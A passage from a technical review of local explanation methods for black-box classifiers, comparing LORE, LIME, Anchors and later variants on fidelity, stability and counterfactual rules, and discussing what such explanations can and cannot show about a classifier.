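A rule gives thresholds, shows which conditions must hold together, and specifies the cases it covers. If correct, the condition "income above 900" gives the applicant a target, which LIME's weight for an income range does not.

However, a rule doesn't rank its conditions or show how close a case is to the threshold. Incomes of 100 and 899 both satisfy "at most 900". LORE also uses only labels. The two spam filters from the linear example both mark only messages with both words as spam, so they would get the same tree, just as they got the same weights.

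A linear surrogate fits some decision boundaries better than a tree does. If a bank refuses every loan larger than ten times the applicant's income, a single line separates the decisions, but a tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate that line with a series of steps. Guidotti and colleagues point out that LORE could use trees whose tests compare two features. Trees are also a poor fit for decisions that depend on small contributions from many features, such as 30 words that each raise a probability slightly.

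The paper shows both kinds of explanation for one case in the German credit data. LORE's rule assigns class 0 if the amount is above 836, the applicant owns a home, there are no other debtors and the credit history is "critical account". Either an amount of at most 836 or a history of "all paid back" would give class 1. LIME lists weights, including 0.11 for the duration of the loan, so a longer loan would have made class 0 less likely by 0.11 on average. Pedreschi and colleagues, who developed LORE, discuss the same case and find LIME's explanation harder to follow. Guidotti and colleagues left experiments on comprehensibility for future work.

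### Changes a person cannot make

Counting violations ignores whether a change is possible. For a 26-year-old, "age at most 25" is closer than "age above 30", but nobody can become younger. Guidotti and colleagues mention this in a footnote to the 2018 paper, but the original LORE doesn't correct for it. One of their examples comes from data on COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The rule assigns high risk to African-American repeat offenders aged 39 or younger, and the counterfactual rules require an age above 40 or a different race.

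The 2022 version lets the user fix features or limit the direction in which they may change. In its loan tree, sex replaces job in the applicant's path, and the two smallest changes that would lead to approval are an income above 900 and being female. If the user fixes sex as male, only the income rule remains. Guidotti and colleagues don't apply such limits in every case, because a judge checking the system may want to know whether a different race would have changed the score, even though the defendant can't act on it.

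The proposed test for these constraints seems too strict. A counterfactual rule passes only if its conditions imply the constraint. But "age at most 25" does not imply "age is 22", so fixing the applicant's age at 22 would rule out even the advice to earn more than 900. Requiring only that the rule's conditions allow the fixed value would be enough.

Restricting which features can change also means that the remaining counterfactual rules require more changes. On a dataset of US census records, LORE gave an average of 2.9 counterfactual rules with 1.3 changes each. With age, race, sex, native country and marital status fixed, it gave an average of 1.8 rules with 2.2 changes each.

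### Hit rates against LIME

In their 2018 experiments, Guidotti and colleagues used the census records ("adult", 48,842 people classified by income), the COMPAS data (over 10,000 defendants) and the German credit data (1,000 borrowers). On each dataset they trained a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine (a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples). They used 80% of the records for training and explained the classifiers' decisions on the rest. They tried LIME with two to ten features and generally kept its best score, which favours LIME. The table shows the average hit.

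| Dataset | Black box | LORE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Random forest | .925 | .880 |
| German | Neural network | .980 | 1.00 |
| German | Support vector machine | 1.00 | .966 |
| COMPAS | Random forest | .941 | .826 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | .987 | .902 |
| COMPAS | Support vector machine | .997 | .900 |
| Adult | Random forest | .901 | .824 |
| Adult | Neural network | .918 | .998 |
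| Adult | Support vector machine | .985 | .987 |

LORE did better in six of the nine combinations, including all three with random forests. LIME did better with the neural network on the German and adult data and, by a tiny margin, with the support vector machine on the adult data. Guidotti and colleagues remark that LORE's score is close to 1 even where it does worse. That description is too favorable for the neural network on the adult data, where LORE's tree contradicted b on 8.2% of instances, so about one in twelve of its rules would explain the wrong decision. LIME's surrogate contradicted b on only 0.2%.

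### Why many counterfactual cases fail

LORE's weakest result is in the earlier comparison of neighbourhoods, where b confirmed the tree's counterfactual cases at a rate of .588, although fidelity was .993. An applicant who followed the counterfactual advice exactly would therefore have had roughly a four in ten chance of getting the same decision again.

These two figures are compatible because LORE takes the threshold from c and places the counterfactual case just beyond it, where a small error in c matters most. Suppose the bank really requires an income of more than 950 from a 22-year-old clerk. In Z, the refused clerks earn up to 820 and the approved ones at least 980. A tree that puts its threshold halfway between, at 900, classifies all these examples correctly. But the bank refuses the clerk in the counterfactual case, who earns 901.

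If the bank's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 820 and 980, a case just above the midpoint will fail half the time. If the case has to cross two such thresholds, independent of each other, it will fail three times out of four. This simple model doesn't apply to categorical features such as job, but it shows how a tree can fit Z almost perfectly and still have a success rate not far above one half.

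A tree can also omit a feature that b uses. If every approved example in Z with an income above 900 has a car, the tree can separate the labels by income alone. The counterfactual case then has a higher income but no car, and a bank that requires both will refuse it. In the 2018 experiments, agreement over all the neighbourhood examples covered by the counterfactual rules was .756, so the errors were not confined to cases right at a threshold.

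The obvious remedy is to query b with each counterfactual case before showing it. This takes one query per case, which is negligible next to the thousands that the genetic search needs. The 2022 version makes this check and withholds any case that fails. But the counterfactual rule that produced the case can remain in the explanation, and a rule such as "income above 900" also covers many cases that nobody has tested.

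A failed check can also help correct the threshold. In the example, one could query b with a clerk identical to the applicant but earning 980. If b approves, seven more queries that each halve the interval between 901 and 980 would locate the bank's own threshold to within 1.

*Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) argues that surrogates capture average behaviour and so often miss the small changes near a boundary that alter a decision. Its method, RaMiCo, searches for such changes using b itself. It pairs records from different classes, copies one feature value at a time from one record to the other, and keeps the changes that alter b's decision. It then averages similar changes into a rule. For example, it combines changes in age from 30 to 35, from 32 to 38 and from 28 to 33 into one change from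 about 30 to about 35. Each original change altered b's decision, but the averaged change might not, so this rule needs checking too.

### Anchors: searching for a rule with the black box

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, do without a surrogate. They look for a rule A that holds for x and nearly guarantees b's decision, whatever values the other features take. The rule's precision is

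prec(A) = P(b(z) = b(x) | z satisfies A)

where z is a perturbed example. A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, 0.95 in their experiments. Since the true precision is unknown, the method requires confidence of at least 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05, that the rule reaches the threshold. Among the rules that qualify, it prefers the one with the greatest coverage, the share of all perturbed examples to which the rule applies.

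For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the presence of "not" and "bad". The method replaces the other words with similar ones of the same grammatical type, and the classifier still returns "positive" almost every time. For tables, the method fixes the features in the rule and samples all the other values together from a real row.

The search builds rules from the bottom up:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every example.
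2. Extend the current rules by one condition that is true of x.
3. Draw examples that satisfy the extended rules, put them to b and estimate each rule's precision.
4. Keep the ten most precise rules.
5. If any of them qualifies as an anchor, record the one with the greatest coverage. Return to step 2 until no extension could cover more than the best anchor found.

Step 3 is a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine and each query is a play. The algorithm spends its queries on the rules that are hardest to rank and stops when the uncertainty is small enough. The number of queries needed depends on how close a rule's precision is to the threshold. With an ordinary confidence bound, it typically takes about 200 queries to show that a rule with a true precision of 0.97 exceeds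 a threshold of 0.95, but about 4,700 for a rule with a precision of 0.955.

If a bank behaved exactly like the loan tree, Anchors could find the shorter rule "clerk with an income of at most 900", because adding an age condition would only reduce the rule's coverage. However, one of the income ranges would have to end at 900, because Anchors works with numerical features that have already been divided into ranges.

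Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well the explanation of one case predicts b's decisions on others. Across three tabular datasets and three types of classifier, anchors predicted correctly on 93 to 99.7% of the cases they covered. LIME's linear surrogates, applied to every case, were right on 66 to 81%. But the average anchor covered only 1 to 29% of cases. When the researchers restricted LIME to its most confident predictions to match the anchors' precision, LIME covered more cases than anchors in five of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier. They tuned that restriction on the test data, which a real user could not do.

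Requiring high precision can also produce an unhelpful rule. When b predicted with a probability of only 0.57 that a person earned more than $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions, including race, sex, occupation and country. Such a rule shows little except that the case is close to the decision boundary, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful for these cases. If b gives the same decision to more than 95% of the perturbed examples, even a rule with no conditions meets the precision threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the classifiers in their tabular examples on balanced data, which makes this less likely.

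The Alan Turing Institute warns that the search may find no suitable rule if the threshold is too strict. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a rule matching x exactly always qualifies, though its coverage is tiny. With coarse ranges, even a rule that fixes every range can fail, because it can still cover both refused and approved cases. Anchors also gives no counterfactual rules, so a refused applicant learns what was sufficient for the refusal but not what would lead to approval.

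In the German credit case, the anchor for class 0 was a credit history of "critical account" and a duration of at most 18 months. The anchor shares only the credit history condition with LORE's rule. Both rules could be correct, since a decision can have more than one sufficient set of conditions.

Guidotti and colleagues also compared the stability of LORE and Anchors. They explained each instance ten times and used the Jaccard index to measure how much the features in the rules overlapped.

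| Dataset | Black box | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Random forest | .76 | .61 |
| German | Neural network | .69 | .53 |
| German | Support vector machine | .82 | .32 |
| COMPAS | Random forest | .75 | .73 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | .83 | .79 |
| COMPAS | Support vector machine | .71 | .70 |
| Adult | Random forest | .70 | .69 |
| Adult | Neural network | .81 | .65 |
| Adult | Support vector machine | .87 | .67 |

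LORE scored higher every time, but in three combinations the difference was only .01 or .02, far less than the variation between instances. The measure also ignores thresholds. If one run gave "income at most 900" and another gave "income at most 1,400", the explanation would count as perfectly stable, although an applicant would get very different advice.

### The later version of LORE

The 2022 version generates five neighbourhoods instead of one and fits a tree to each, to reduce the effect of chance in any one neighbourhood. It merges the five trees into one that makes the same predictions as the five combined, and takes the rules from the merged tree. If the merged tree contradicts b on x, the procedure starts again, which happened in 0.4% of cases. Restarting removes the misleading explanations that caused LORE's lower hit rates.

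Guidotti and colleagues compared this version with earlier methods, averaging over several datasets and four types of black box. They measured instability, where lower is better, both between explanations of similar instances and between five explanations of the same instance. The table also includes a variant that fits a new tree to the five trees' answers instead of merging the trees.

| Method | Instability, similar instances | Instability, repeated runs | Rule coverage | Rule precision |
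|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORE, 2018 | .123 | .259 | .492 | .993 |
| LORE, 2022 | .073 | .107 | .742 | .772 |
| 2022 variant without merging | .083 | .107 | .485 | .998 |
| Anchors | .174 | .651 | .284 | .912 |
| LIME | .787 | .159 | – | – |

The new version is more stable on both measures, and its rules cover more of the neighbourhood. But the rules' precision fell from .993 to .772, so on average b's prediction differed from the rule's on nearly a quarter of the examples the rule covered. The variant without merging kept almost all of the gain in stability and had a precision of .998. It was also slightly faster, at 285 seconds per explanation against 316. The variant looks like the better choice for someone who wants to rely on the rule.

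An appendix reports a much higher precision for the merged version, between .96 and 1.00, on the adult, COMPAS and German data, so the loss may come mainly from other datasets. The German results suggest a different problem, because the average rule there had fewer than one condition, covered 87% of the neighbourhood and had a precision of 1.00. So b gave at least 87% of the examples the same decision as x, although the search was meant to produce equal numbers of examples with the same decision and with a different one. A rule has no conditions when the tree has nothing to separate, and such a tree has no counterfactual rules.

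Guidotti and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial classifiers whose relevant features they knew. The new LORE identified these features better than the other methods when there were at most 16 features in total. With more features, it was about as good as LIME and SHAP on rule-based classifiers and slightly worse on linear ones.

The original LORE handled only tabular data with two classes. The new version handles more than two classes, as well as classifiers that give one case several labels. In one medical example, b assigned two disease codes to a list of symptoms. According to the counterfactual rules, b would have assigned only one code if cough had been absent and either pneumonia had been absent or hypertrophy had been present.

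For images and text, the 2022 version uses LIME's binary features, so the tree tests whether a patch or word is present. In one example, the tree explained the classification of a handwritten 9 by the presence of three patches, and the classifier would have labelled the image a 4 if one of them had been white. For a newsgroup post classified as "atheism", the counterfactual rules listed words whose absence would have changed the class to "Christian". The genetic search can only hide patches or delete words, so it produces the same unrealistic examples as LIME. Guidotti and colleagues suggest using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from them. Altering those numbers instead of the patches or words could give more realistic neighbours.

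## Measuring whether the surrogate matches the classifier

A rule or a list of weights is just as easy to read when the surrogate c imitates the black box b badly, so the reader needs separate evidence that the two match. Researchers use several tests, though a poor surrogate can do well on any one of them. They compare the outputs of c and b on the neighbourhood Z or on fresh examples, check whether the explanation contains features they know b uses, and check whether it stays the same when they repeat the procedure or change x slightly.

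### Agreement on the neighbourhood

Bodria and colleagues define fidelity as the agreement between c and b on the examples used to fit c. Fidelity can be high for a surrogate that explains nothing, even when the neighbourhood contains both decisions. Suppose the neighbourhood of a refused applicant contains 100 applications and the bank refuses 95 of them. A surrogate that always predicts "refuse" agrees with the bank on 95%. It also predicts the applicant's decision correctly, so its hit is 1, but it uses no features. Another surrogate correctly predicts all five approvals but also predicts approval for six applications that the bank refuses. Its agreement is only 94%, although it has located roughly where the decision changes.

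| Measure | Always "refuse" | Five approvals found, six errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95% | 94% |
| Agreement within each decision, averaged | 50% | 97% |
| F1 score for refusals | .974 | .967 |
| F1 score for approvals | 0 | .625 |

A surrogate that always gives the same answer scores poorly if its agreement with the black box b is calculated separately for each decision and then averaged, or if the F1 score is calculated for the rarer decision. It also scores poorly on a neighbourhood split evenly between the two decisions, which LORE aims for, because it then agrees with b only half the time.

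When b returns probabilities, the usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(b(z) − c(z))² / Σ(b(z) − b̄)²

where b̄ is the average output of b on the examples. A surrogate that returns the same number everywhere can't score above 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. But R² is harsh where b hardly varies. If b's probabilities are spread evenly between 0.94 and 0.96 and the surrogate is always off by 0.01, R² is −2. The same error gives an R² of .999 if the probabilities are spread between 0 and 1.

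The root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, has the opposite weakness. It can be low merely because the classifier returns nearly the same probability for every example. This may be why, in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, a linear surrogate for a simple probabilistic classifier had an RMSE of only .001 on breast-cancer data at LIME's default kernel width.

### Fresh examples and common examples

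A surrogate can also score well on the examples used to fit it by memorising them. A linear surrogate with 30 weights and an intercept can fit 30 examples perfectly, whatever b outputs. With 5,000 examples the problem almost disappears for a linear surrogate, but a deep tree can still fit chance patterns in the sample. Scoring c on new examples from the same neighbourhood prevents memorisation from inflating the score.

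Even on fresh examples, the scores of different methods are not comparable if each method draws its own. Suppose b(x) = x² and the instance is x = 1. One method fits a straight line to examples spread evenly within 0.2 of 1, and another to examples spread evenly within 3 of 1. Both lines have a slope of 2, so the two methods give the feature the same weight.

| R² on examples | Line fitted within 0.2 of x | Line fitted within 3 of x |
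|---|---|---|
| Within 0.2 of x | .997 | −166 |
| Within 3 of x | .16 | .625 |

The first method scores .997 on its own examples and the second scores .625 on its own, although their explanations are identical. The scores differ because b curves more over a longer distance. Scoring both methods on the same examples also shows that the second line is about 3 units too high near x, even though its slope is right. Someone still has to choose those examples, and each line scores better than the other on the range it was fitted to.

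The comparison in *ABLE* tested each method on examples drawn by that method. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* scored all its methods on 50,000 fresh examples drawn in the same way for a given kernel width, which is the sounder design.

### Features known to matter

Another kind of test uses a classifier that people can read, so that they can compare the explanation with the features the classifier used. LIME's developers did this in 2016 with book and DVD reviews. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, and limited LIME's explanations to ten words. On average, LIME recovered over 90% of the words the classifier used, for both types of classifier and both sets of reviews. A competing method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where changing a single word often has no effect.

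This test was a useful but easy early check. Recall measures only the share of true features that appear in the explanation. If a classifier used four words, an explanation listing those four and six irrelevant ones would score 100%. The test also ignored the size and sign of the weights. Both types of classifier worked on the presence of words, as LIME's surrogate does. We can therefore infer little from the result about a neural network that works on embeddings, for which nobody knows the true features.

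Bodria and colleagues describe tests that don't require a true list of the features b uses. A deletion test removes features in the order of importance given by the explanation and tracks b's output, which should fall sharply at the start. Their faithfulness measure is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between each feature's importance and the effect of removing it. Because these tests query b directly, a neighbourhood that is easy to fit can't inflate the score. However, the results depend on what replaces the removed features. Like leave-one-out, the tests can also miss words that are each sufficient for the decision.

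### One tree per case or one tree for all

The surrogate approach assumes that b is simpler near x than overall. LORE's developers tested this in 2018 by comparing LORE's local trees with a single global tree fitted to b's decisions on all the test records.

| Dataset | Tree | Hit | Fidelity (F1) | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Local | .925 | .988 | 4.95 |
| German credit | Global | .880 | .571 | 6 |
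| COMPAS | Local | .942 | .992 | 4.72 |
| COMPAS | Global | .902 | .935 | 12 |

The local trees' score of .988 and the global tree's score of .571 come from different test sets, so the gap between them doesn't settle which kind of tree matches the classifier b better. Each local tree was scored on about 1,000 artificial examples, split roughly evenly between the two decisions. The global tree was scored on the 200 real records to which it was fitted. For a single tree, the average hit over those records is its rate of agreement with b, so the global tree agreed with b on 88% of them. The same predictions would also give an F1 score of .571 if the tree and b agreed on 160 records with the more common decision and 16 with the rarer one, and disagreed on 24. The F1 score is low mainly because the rarer decision made up so few of the records.

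The hits are easier to compare because they cover the same records. On the German data, the local trees' predictions differed from b's on about 15 of the 200 records, and the global tree's on 24. This supports the assumption, though less strongly, and the local trees were also smaller. The global tree did worse even though its training data included b's decision on every record it was tested on.

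However, each local tree had about five times as many examples to learn from. Letting the global tree query b for more examples, as TREPAN did for neural networks, might narrow the gap. The comparison also doesn't show how well the global tree does on the local neighbourhoods, or how well a local tree does on real applicants who resemble x. LORE's developers describe the figures as averages over several classifiers, but LORE's hit rates match its random-forest results almost exactly, so the test may cover only random forests.

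*Meaningful Insights* (Visani, 2023) presents GLEAMS, one compromise between the two designs. GLEAMS divides the feature space into parts and needs training only once, but gives both local and global explanations.

### Why the explanation changes

LIME's random sampling can change which features the user sees. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (*S-LIME*, 2021) explained one prediction of a random forest on breast-cancer data 100 times, with 1,000 examples and five features per run. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. Tan and colleagues saw similar variation on a photograph even with 16,384 examples per run.

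Random variation in a weight normally shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many queries. Feature selection makes small variations more visible. If two features are almost tied for fifth place, a small change in their estimated importance decides which one the user sees.

Zhou and colleagues use this to decide how many examples are needed. The Lasso adds features one by one, each time choosing the feature most correlated with the part of b's output that the surrogate does not yet explain. S-LIME adds a test to each choice:

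1. Calculate the correlations ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ of the two leading features from n examples.
2. Accept the leader if ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ is larger than Z·√(2s²/n). Here s² measures how much the difference varies from one example to another, and Z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The factor 2 is there because a repeated run would vary as well.
3. Otherwise, work out the value Zₚ that the present lead would satisfy, increase the number of examples to n·(Z/Zₚ)², and start again.

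If 1,000 examples give a Zₚ of 0.84, S-LIME requires about 3,800, but if they give 0.25, it requires about 43,000. Two features that matter equally would never pass the test, so Zhou and colleagues allow an upper limit on the number of examples. The explanation switches between two such features only because the list is too short for both, so a longer list would be more informative than more queries.

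For images, Garreau and Mardaoui prove how many examples are enough to bring LIME's unpenalised weights within a distance ε of their final values with high probability. This number is proportional to d⁷·e^(4/ν²)/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of patches and ν is the kernel width. Doubling the number of patches multiplies it by 128, apart from that factor, and reducing the width from 0.5 to 0.25 multiplies it by about 7 × 10²⁰. Like the bound for tables, this is a worst-case guarantee, but it shows why narrow kernels and finely divided images are difficult.

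Tabular LIME's weights can jump when x itself crosses the boundary of a range, and using more examples doesn't prevent this. If a slight change to x has a 2% chance of moving each of ten features into another range, about 18% of such changes will move at least one. The explanation may then change even though b behaves the same on both sides of the boundary.

A change in the explanation can also be correct. If b really uses different features on the two sides of a threshold, two similar applicants should get different explanations. Bodria and colleagues measure stability over nearby instances by the largest value of

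‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e(x) is the explanation of x and x′ is a nearby instance. A smaller value means a more stable explanation, although the survey's wording suggests the reverse. The measure can't distinguish an accident of the procedure from a real change in b.

### Stability indices and uncertain weights

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures of stability across repeated runs on the same instance. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of features that two runs have in common. Ten runs give 45 pairs, and if every pair shares six of seven features, the VSI is 86 out of 100. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the 95% confidence intervals of a feature's weight across the runs that selected it. It is the share of pairs of intervals that overlap, calculated for each feature and then averaged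 over the features.

Visani and colleagues applied the indices to a model trained on loan data from several Italian financial institutions. Ten runs for the same borrower gave consistent explanations with a suitable kernel width and penalty, but very different ones with a bad choice. The researchers also found that LIME gave almost equal weights to most features when the model used 100 of them, because distances become uninformative in so many dimensions. Such near-ties make feature selection unstable.

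Overlapping intervals are a lenient standard. If the intervals correctly describe the random variation, those from two independent runs will overlap more than 99% of the time, however wide they are. CSI can therefore be high even when the weights vary a lot. But *OptiLIME* found a lower CSI at narrow kernel widths, which suggests that the intervals there are too short. Visani and colleagues caution that consistent explanations may still match the classifier poorly.

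OptiLIME is designed to satisfy both requirements. The user sets a target R², such as 0.9, and the method searches for the largest kernel width that reaches it. The R² is still measured over a neighbourhood whose size the method sets.

Other methods estimate the uncertainty of the weights. BayLIME replaces the ordinary linear fit with a Bayesian one, which starts from a prior assumption about the weights and updates it with b's outputs. It reports the average weights after the update, which a bad prior can bias. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* describes BMB-LIME, which fits curved surrogates to many random resamples of the examples and uses a Bayesian treatment of uncertainty from an earlier method, BayesLIME.

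An interval around a weight usually accounts only for the limited number of examples, not for the misfit of the linear form or the choice of width. For the spam filter with "free" and "prize", if all examples count equally, the interval would shrink to a point at 0.40 with enough queries, even though deleting either word from the actual message lowers the probability by 0.60.

A Bayesian fit doesn't guarantee stability either. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, BayLIME was less stable than ordinary LIME on all eight datasets, though it had a higher R² on seven. This is odd because both methods used the same scheme for examples and proximity weights. The paper doesn't explain the result.

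### Is LIME unstable?

*ABLE* describes LIME as unstable, whereas *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, which measured something different, reports stability scores between .980 and .999 for LIME's linear surrogates.

*ABLE* compares the top five features before and after adding slight noise to x. LIME's Jaccard index averaged .878 but was .311 for one neural network on forest cover data. The neural-tree paper keeps x fixed, repeats the procedure with new random examples, and compares whole lists of weights by cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 when the weights have the same proportions, and large weights affect it far more than small ones.

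Cosine similarity can stay almost unchanged when an explanation's top five features change. Suppose one explanation has the weights 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06, 0.051 and 0.049, and another swaps the last two. Their cosine similarity is above .9999, but they share only four of their top five features, so the Jaccard index is 4/6, or .67. If no explanation in the *ABLE* test had lost more than one of its five features, an average Jaccard index of .878 would mean that about 37% of them lost one. The Jaccard index does not measure the direction of a feature's effect, so it stays at 1 even if every weight changes sign.

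On the breast-cancer data, the measure matters a lot even when x stays fixed. Zhou and colleagues found only three consistent features, while the neural-tree paper reports a stability of .997. The classifiers being explained were also different, so the measure may not account for the whole gap.

The neural-tree paper also measures "regularity", the average cosine similarity between the explanation of x and those of the two nearest real records, which is closer to what *ABLE* tests. Linear surrogates scored only .654 to .976. The two records are probably further from x than *ABLE*'s noisy copies, so the explanations may differ partly because b itself behaves differently there. In these tests, LIME's weights are nearly constant over repeated runs, but its list of top features is less reliable, and its explanations of neighbouring cases can differ considerably.

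High stability and regularity scores do not establish fidelity. DLIME, which involves no random sampling, had a perfect stability score on all eight datasets in the neural-tree paper, but an R² of only .260 on California house prices. A method that returned the same weights for every instance would score perfectly on both stability and regularity.

### More flexible surrogates

If a linear surrogate fits badly even close to x, one can use a nonlinear surrogate instead. HF-LIME, the method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, builds its surrogate from hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a threshold and rise linearly on the other. For example, c = 0.9 − 0.002·max(0, income − 900) keeps the probability of refusal at 0.9 up to an income of 900 and lowers it to 0.7 at 1,000. The surrogate can add many hinge functions and multiply them to represent interactions between features.

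The paper compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, which samples from a ball around x like HF-LIME but fits a linear surrogate. Over five datasets, three types of classifier and six kernel widths, LEMON's RMSE was on average 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's better sampling therefore reduced the error substantially without making the surrogate any harder to read than LIME's. The table shows the RMSE at LIME's default width.

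| Dataset | Random forest, LEMON | Random forest, HF-LIME | Neural network, LEMON | Neural network, HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | .124 | .065 | .273 | .202 |
| Diabetes | .100 | .062 | .145 | .139 |
| Breast cancer | .065 | .040 | .228 | .287 |
| Credit | .145 | .090 | .321 | .308 |
| Liver | .093 | .068 | .297 | .269 |

Curved surrogates clearly helped with the random forests. With the neural networks, the improvement at this width was about 4% on two datasets, and the linear surrogate did better on the breast-cancer data. The gains for networks were often larger in smaller neighbourhoods. For example, the error on the diabetes data fell from .015 to .001 at a width of 0.1.

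The paper asserts that hinge models are about as interpretable as linear ones but doesn't test this with readers. Reading the full surrogate means following several thresholds and slopes per feature. HF-LIME can instead combine the coefficients into one number per feature, but this discards the bends that improved the fit and can mislead. For example, a straight line with slope 1 is the sum of a hinge with coefficient +1 above the threshold and another with coefficient −1 below it. If the method adds the coefficients, a feature with this steady effect gets a total of zero.

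*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* makes the tree more flexible instead. It fits an ordinary decision tree, converts it into a small neural network, and replaces each yes-or-no test with a gradual transition. It then adjusts the network to match b on the weighted examples. The black boxes used for testing were neural networks with four hidden layers.

| Dataset | R², linear | R², ordinary tree | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
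|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | .527 | .686 | .785 | .997 | .991 |
| Iris | .554 | .777 | .860 | .994 | .943 |
| Wine | .321 | .395 | .518 | .999 | .998 |
| Digits | .243 | .440 | .577 | .980 | .816 |
| Forest cover | .362 | .556 | .632 | .984 | .931 |
| California housing | .297 | .890 | .960 | .999 | .973 |
| Diabetes | .886 | .562 | .920 | .999 | .998 |
| Ames housing | .865 | .506 | .713 | .998 | .990 |

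The average R² rises from .51 for linear surrogates to .60 for ordinary trees and .75 for neural trees. The Ames data are an exception, probably because the network's predictions are close to linear near most houses. In tests with more complex black boxes, the linear R² often dropped below .2 when the network had three or more hidden layers, while the R² for neural trees fell much less.

Part of this gain might be achievable without a new surrogate. GLIME is linear but chooses its examples differently, and it scored higher than the neural tree on both the breast-cancer data (.825) and the Ames data (.913). That comparison is fair only if GLIME's examples were not easier to fit.

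The neural tree was less stable than the linear surrogate on every dataset, most noticeably on the digits. The paper suggests that some variation may increase the chance of finding a more faithful explanation, but a user who runs the method once cannot tell which explanation they got. The neural tree's regularity was higher than the linear surrogate's on four datasets and lower on the other four.

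The surrogate is also harder to read than it looks. In an ordinary tree, the rule for a case's path is the exact reason for the tree's answer. With gradual transitions, a case near a threshold belongs partly to both branches. At the paper's initial setting, if a feature runs from 0 to 1, a case 0.1 above a threshold gets a value of only 0.10 from that test, where an ordinary tree would give 1. Training may sharpen the transition but doesn't have to. The paper proposes printing the most likely path as a rule, but the other paths also contribute to the surrogate's output, so the R² in the table describes the whole network, not the printed rule.

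## What the explanation shows about the classifier

Suppose a surrogate c matches the black box b closely on fresh examples near x and gives the same explanation every time. The refused applicant reads that the software refused the loan "because the applicant is young and has no job". This sentence could make any of three claims:

1. The surrogate c, which uses age and employment, predicts b's decisions near x.
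2. The decision of b depends on age and employment, so changing them can change the decision.
3. b reached its decision by these reasons, for example by applying a rule about young people without jobs.

A high fidelity score supports the first claim but doesn't establish the second. Even a complete record of b's decisions can't establish the third.

### Programs that agree but work differently

Consider three lending programs that receive an applicant's age, job and length of employment record.

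- Program A applies a rule that a manager wrote: refuse anyone aged 25 or younger who has no job.
- Program B estimates from age and job how likely the applicant is to default, and refuses if the estimate exceeds 20%. Only applicants aged 25 or younger without a job exceed that limit.
- Program C refuses anyone with an employment record of less than two years and ignores everything else.

In the neighbourhood Z, every young applicant without a job happens to have a short record, and everyone else has a long one. The three programs therefore give the same decisions on Z, and a surrogate that uses age and job fits all three perfectly.

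| Claim | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| c predicts the decisions on Z | true | true | true |
| The decision depends on age and job | true | true | false |
| The program applied a rule about young people without jobs | true | false | false |

As in the earlier example of two banks, a young applicant with no job and a long record distinguishes program C from A and B, because only C grants the loan. But A and B agree on every possible application, so queries that return only decisions cannot tell them apart. B's risk estimates would distinguish it from A, but two other programs could compute the same estimates by different steps. To settle the third claim, someone has to inspect the program or the documents behind it.

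*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists "implementation invariance" among the properties an explanation method may have. A method has this property if any two models with the same outputs on all inputs get the same explanation. LIME has it, apart from variation caused by random sampling, because it uses only b's outputs. This is an advantage for the second claim, which concerns only inputs and outputs, but it means LIME can't provide any evidence for the third.

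The second claim can also be tested directly, without a surrogate. If two applications differ only in age and b always decides them differently, b depends on age. Proving that b ignores age is much harder, because b could decide both applications the same way in a thousand such pairs and still use age for applicants who own two cars.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a real case in which perhaps only one of the first two claims was true. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to defendants' COMPAS risk scores. Because the linear model used race, ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. According to Rudin, COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with those two features. The linear model could then have used race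 to compensate for nonlinearity it couldn't represent, and still have predicted the scores fairly accurately.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models with identical predictions get different explanations. The study covered 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons between tree-based, linear and neural models, and ranked each model's features by their Shapley values. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' lists was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order. For one defendant whom both models rated high-risk, a tree-based model gave the most weight to prior convictions (38%), while a logistic regression gave the most to age (42%).

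Two classifiers can make the same decision on every recorded case and still have different Shapley values, and both explanations can be right. Classifiers with the same output on every possible input would have identical Shapley values, so these two must differ in their underlying scores or on inputs outside the data. An adviser who trains a stand-in classifier on a bank's past decisions therefore can't assume that the stand-in's most important features match the bank's, even if it reproduces every recorded decision.

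### Causes inside the classifier and in the world

Garreau and von Luxburg describe a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, probably because asthmatic patients had received the quickest treatment. An explanation that lists asthma as lowering the predicted risk would be correct about the model, but it would be dangerously wrong to conclude that asthma itself makes pneumonia less deadly. The explanation would still be useful, because a doctor who saw it could stop the hospital from deploying the model.

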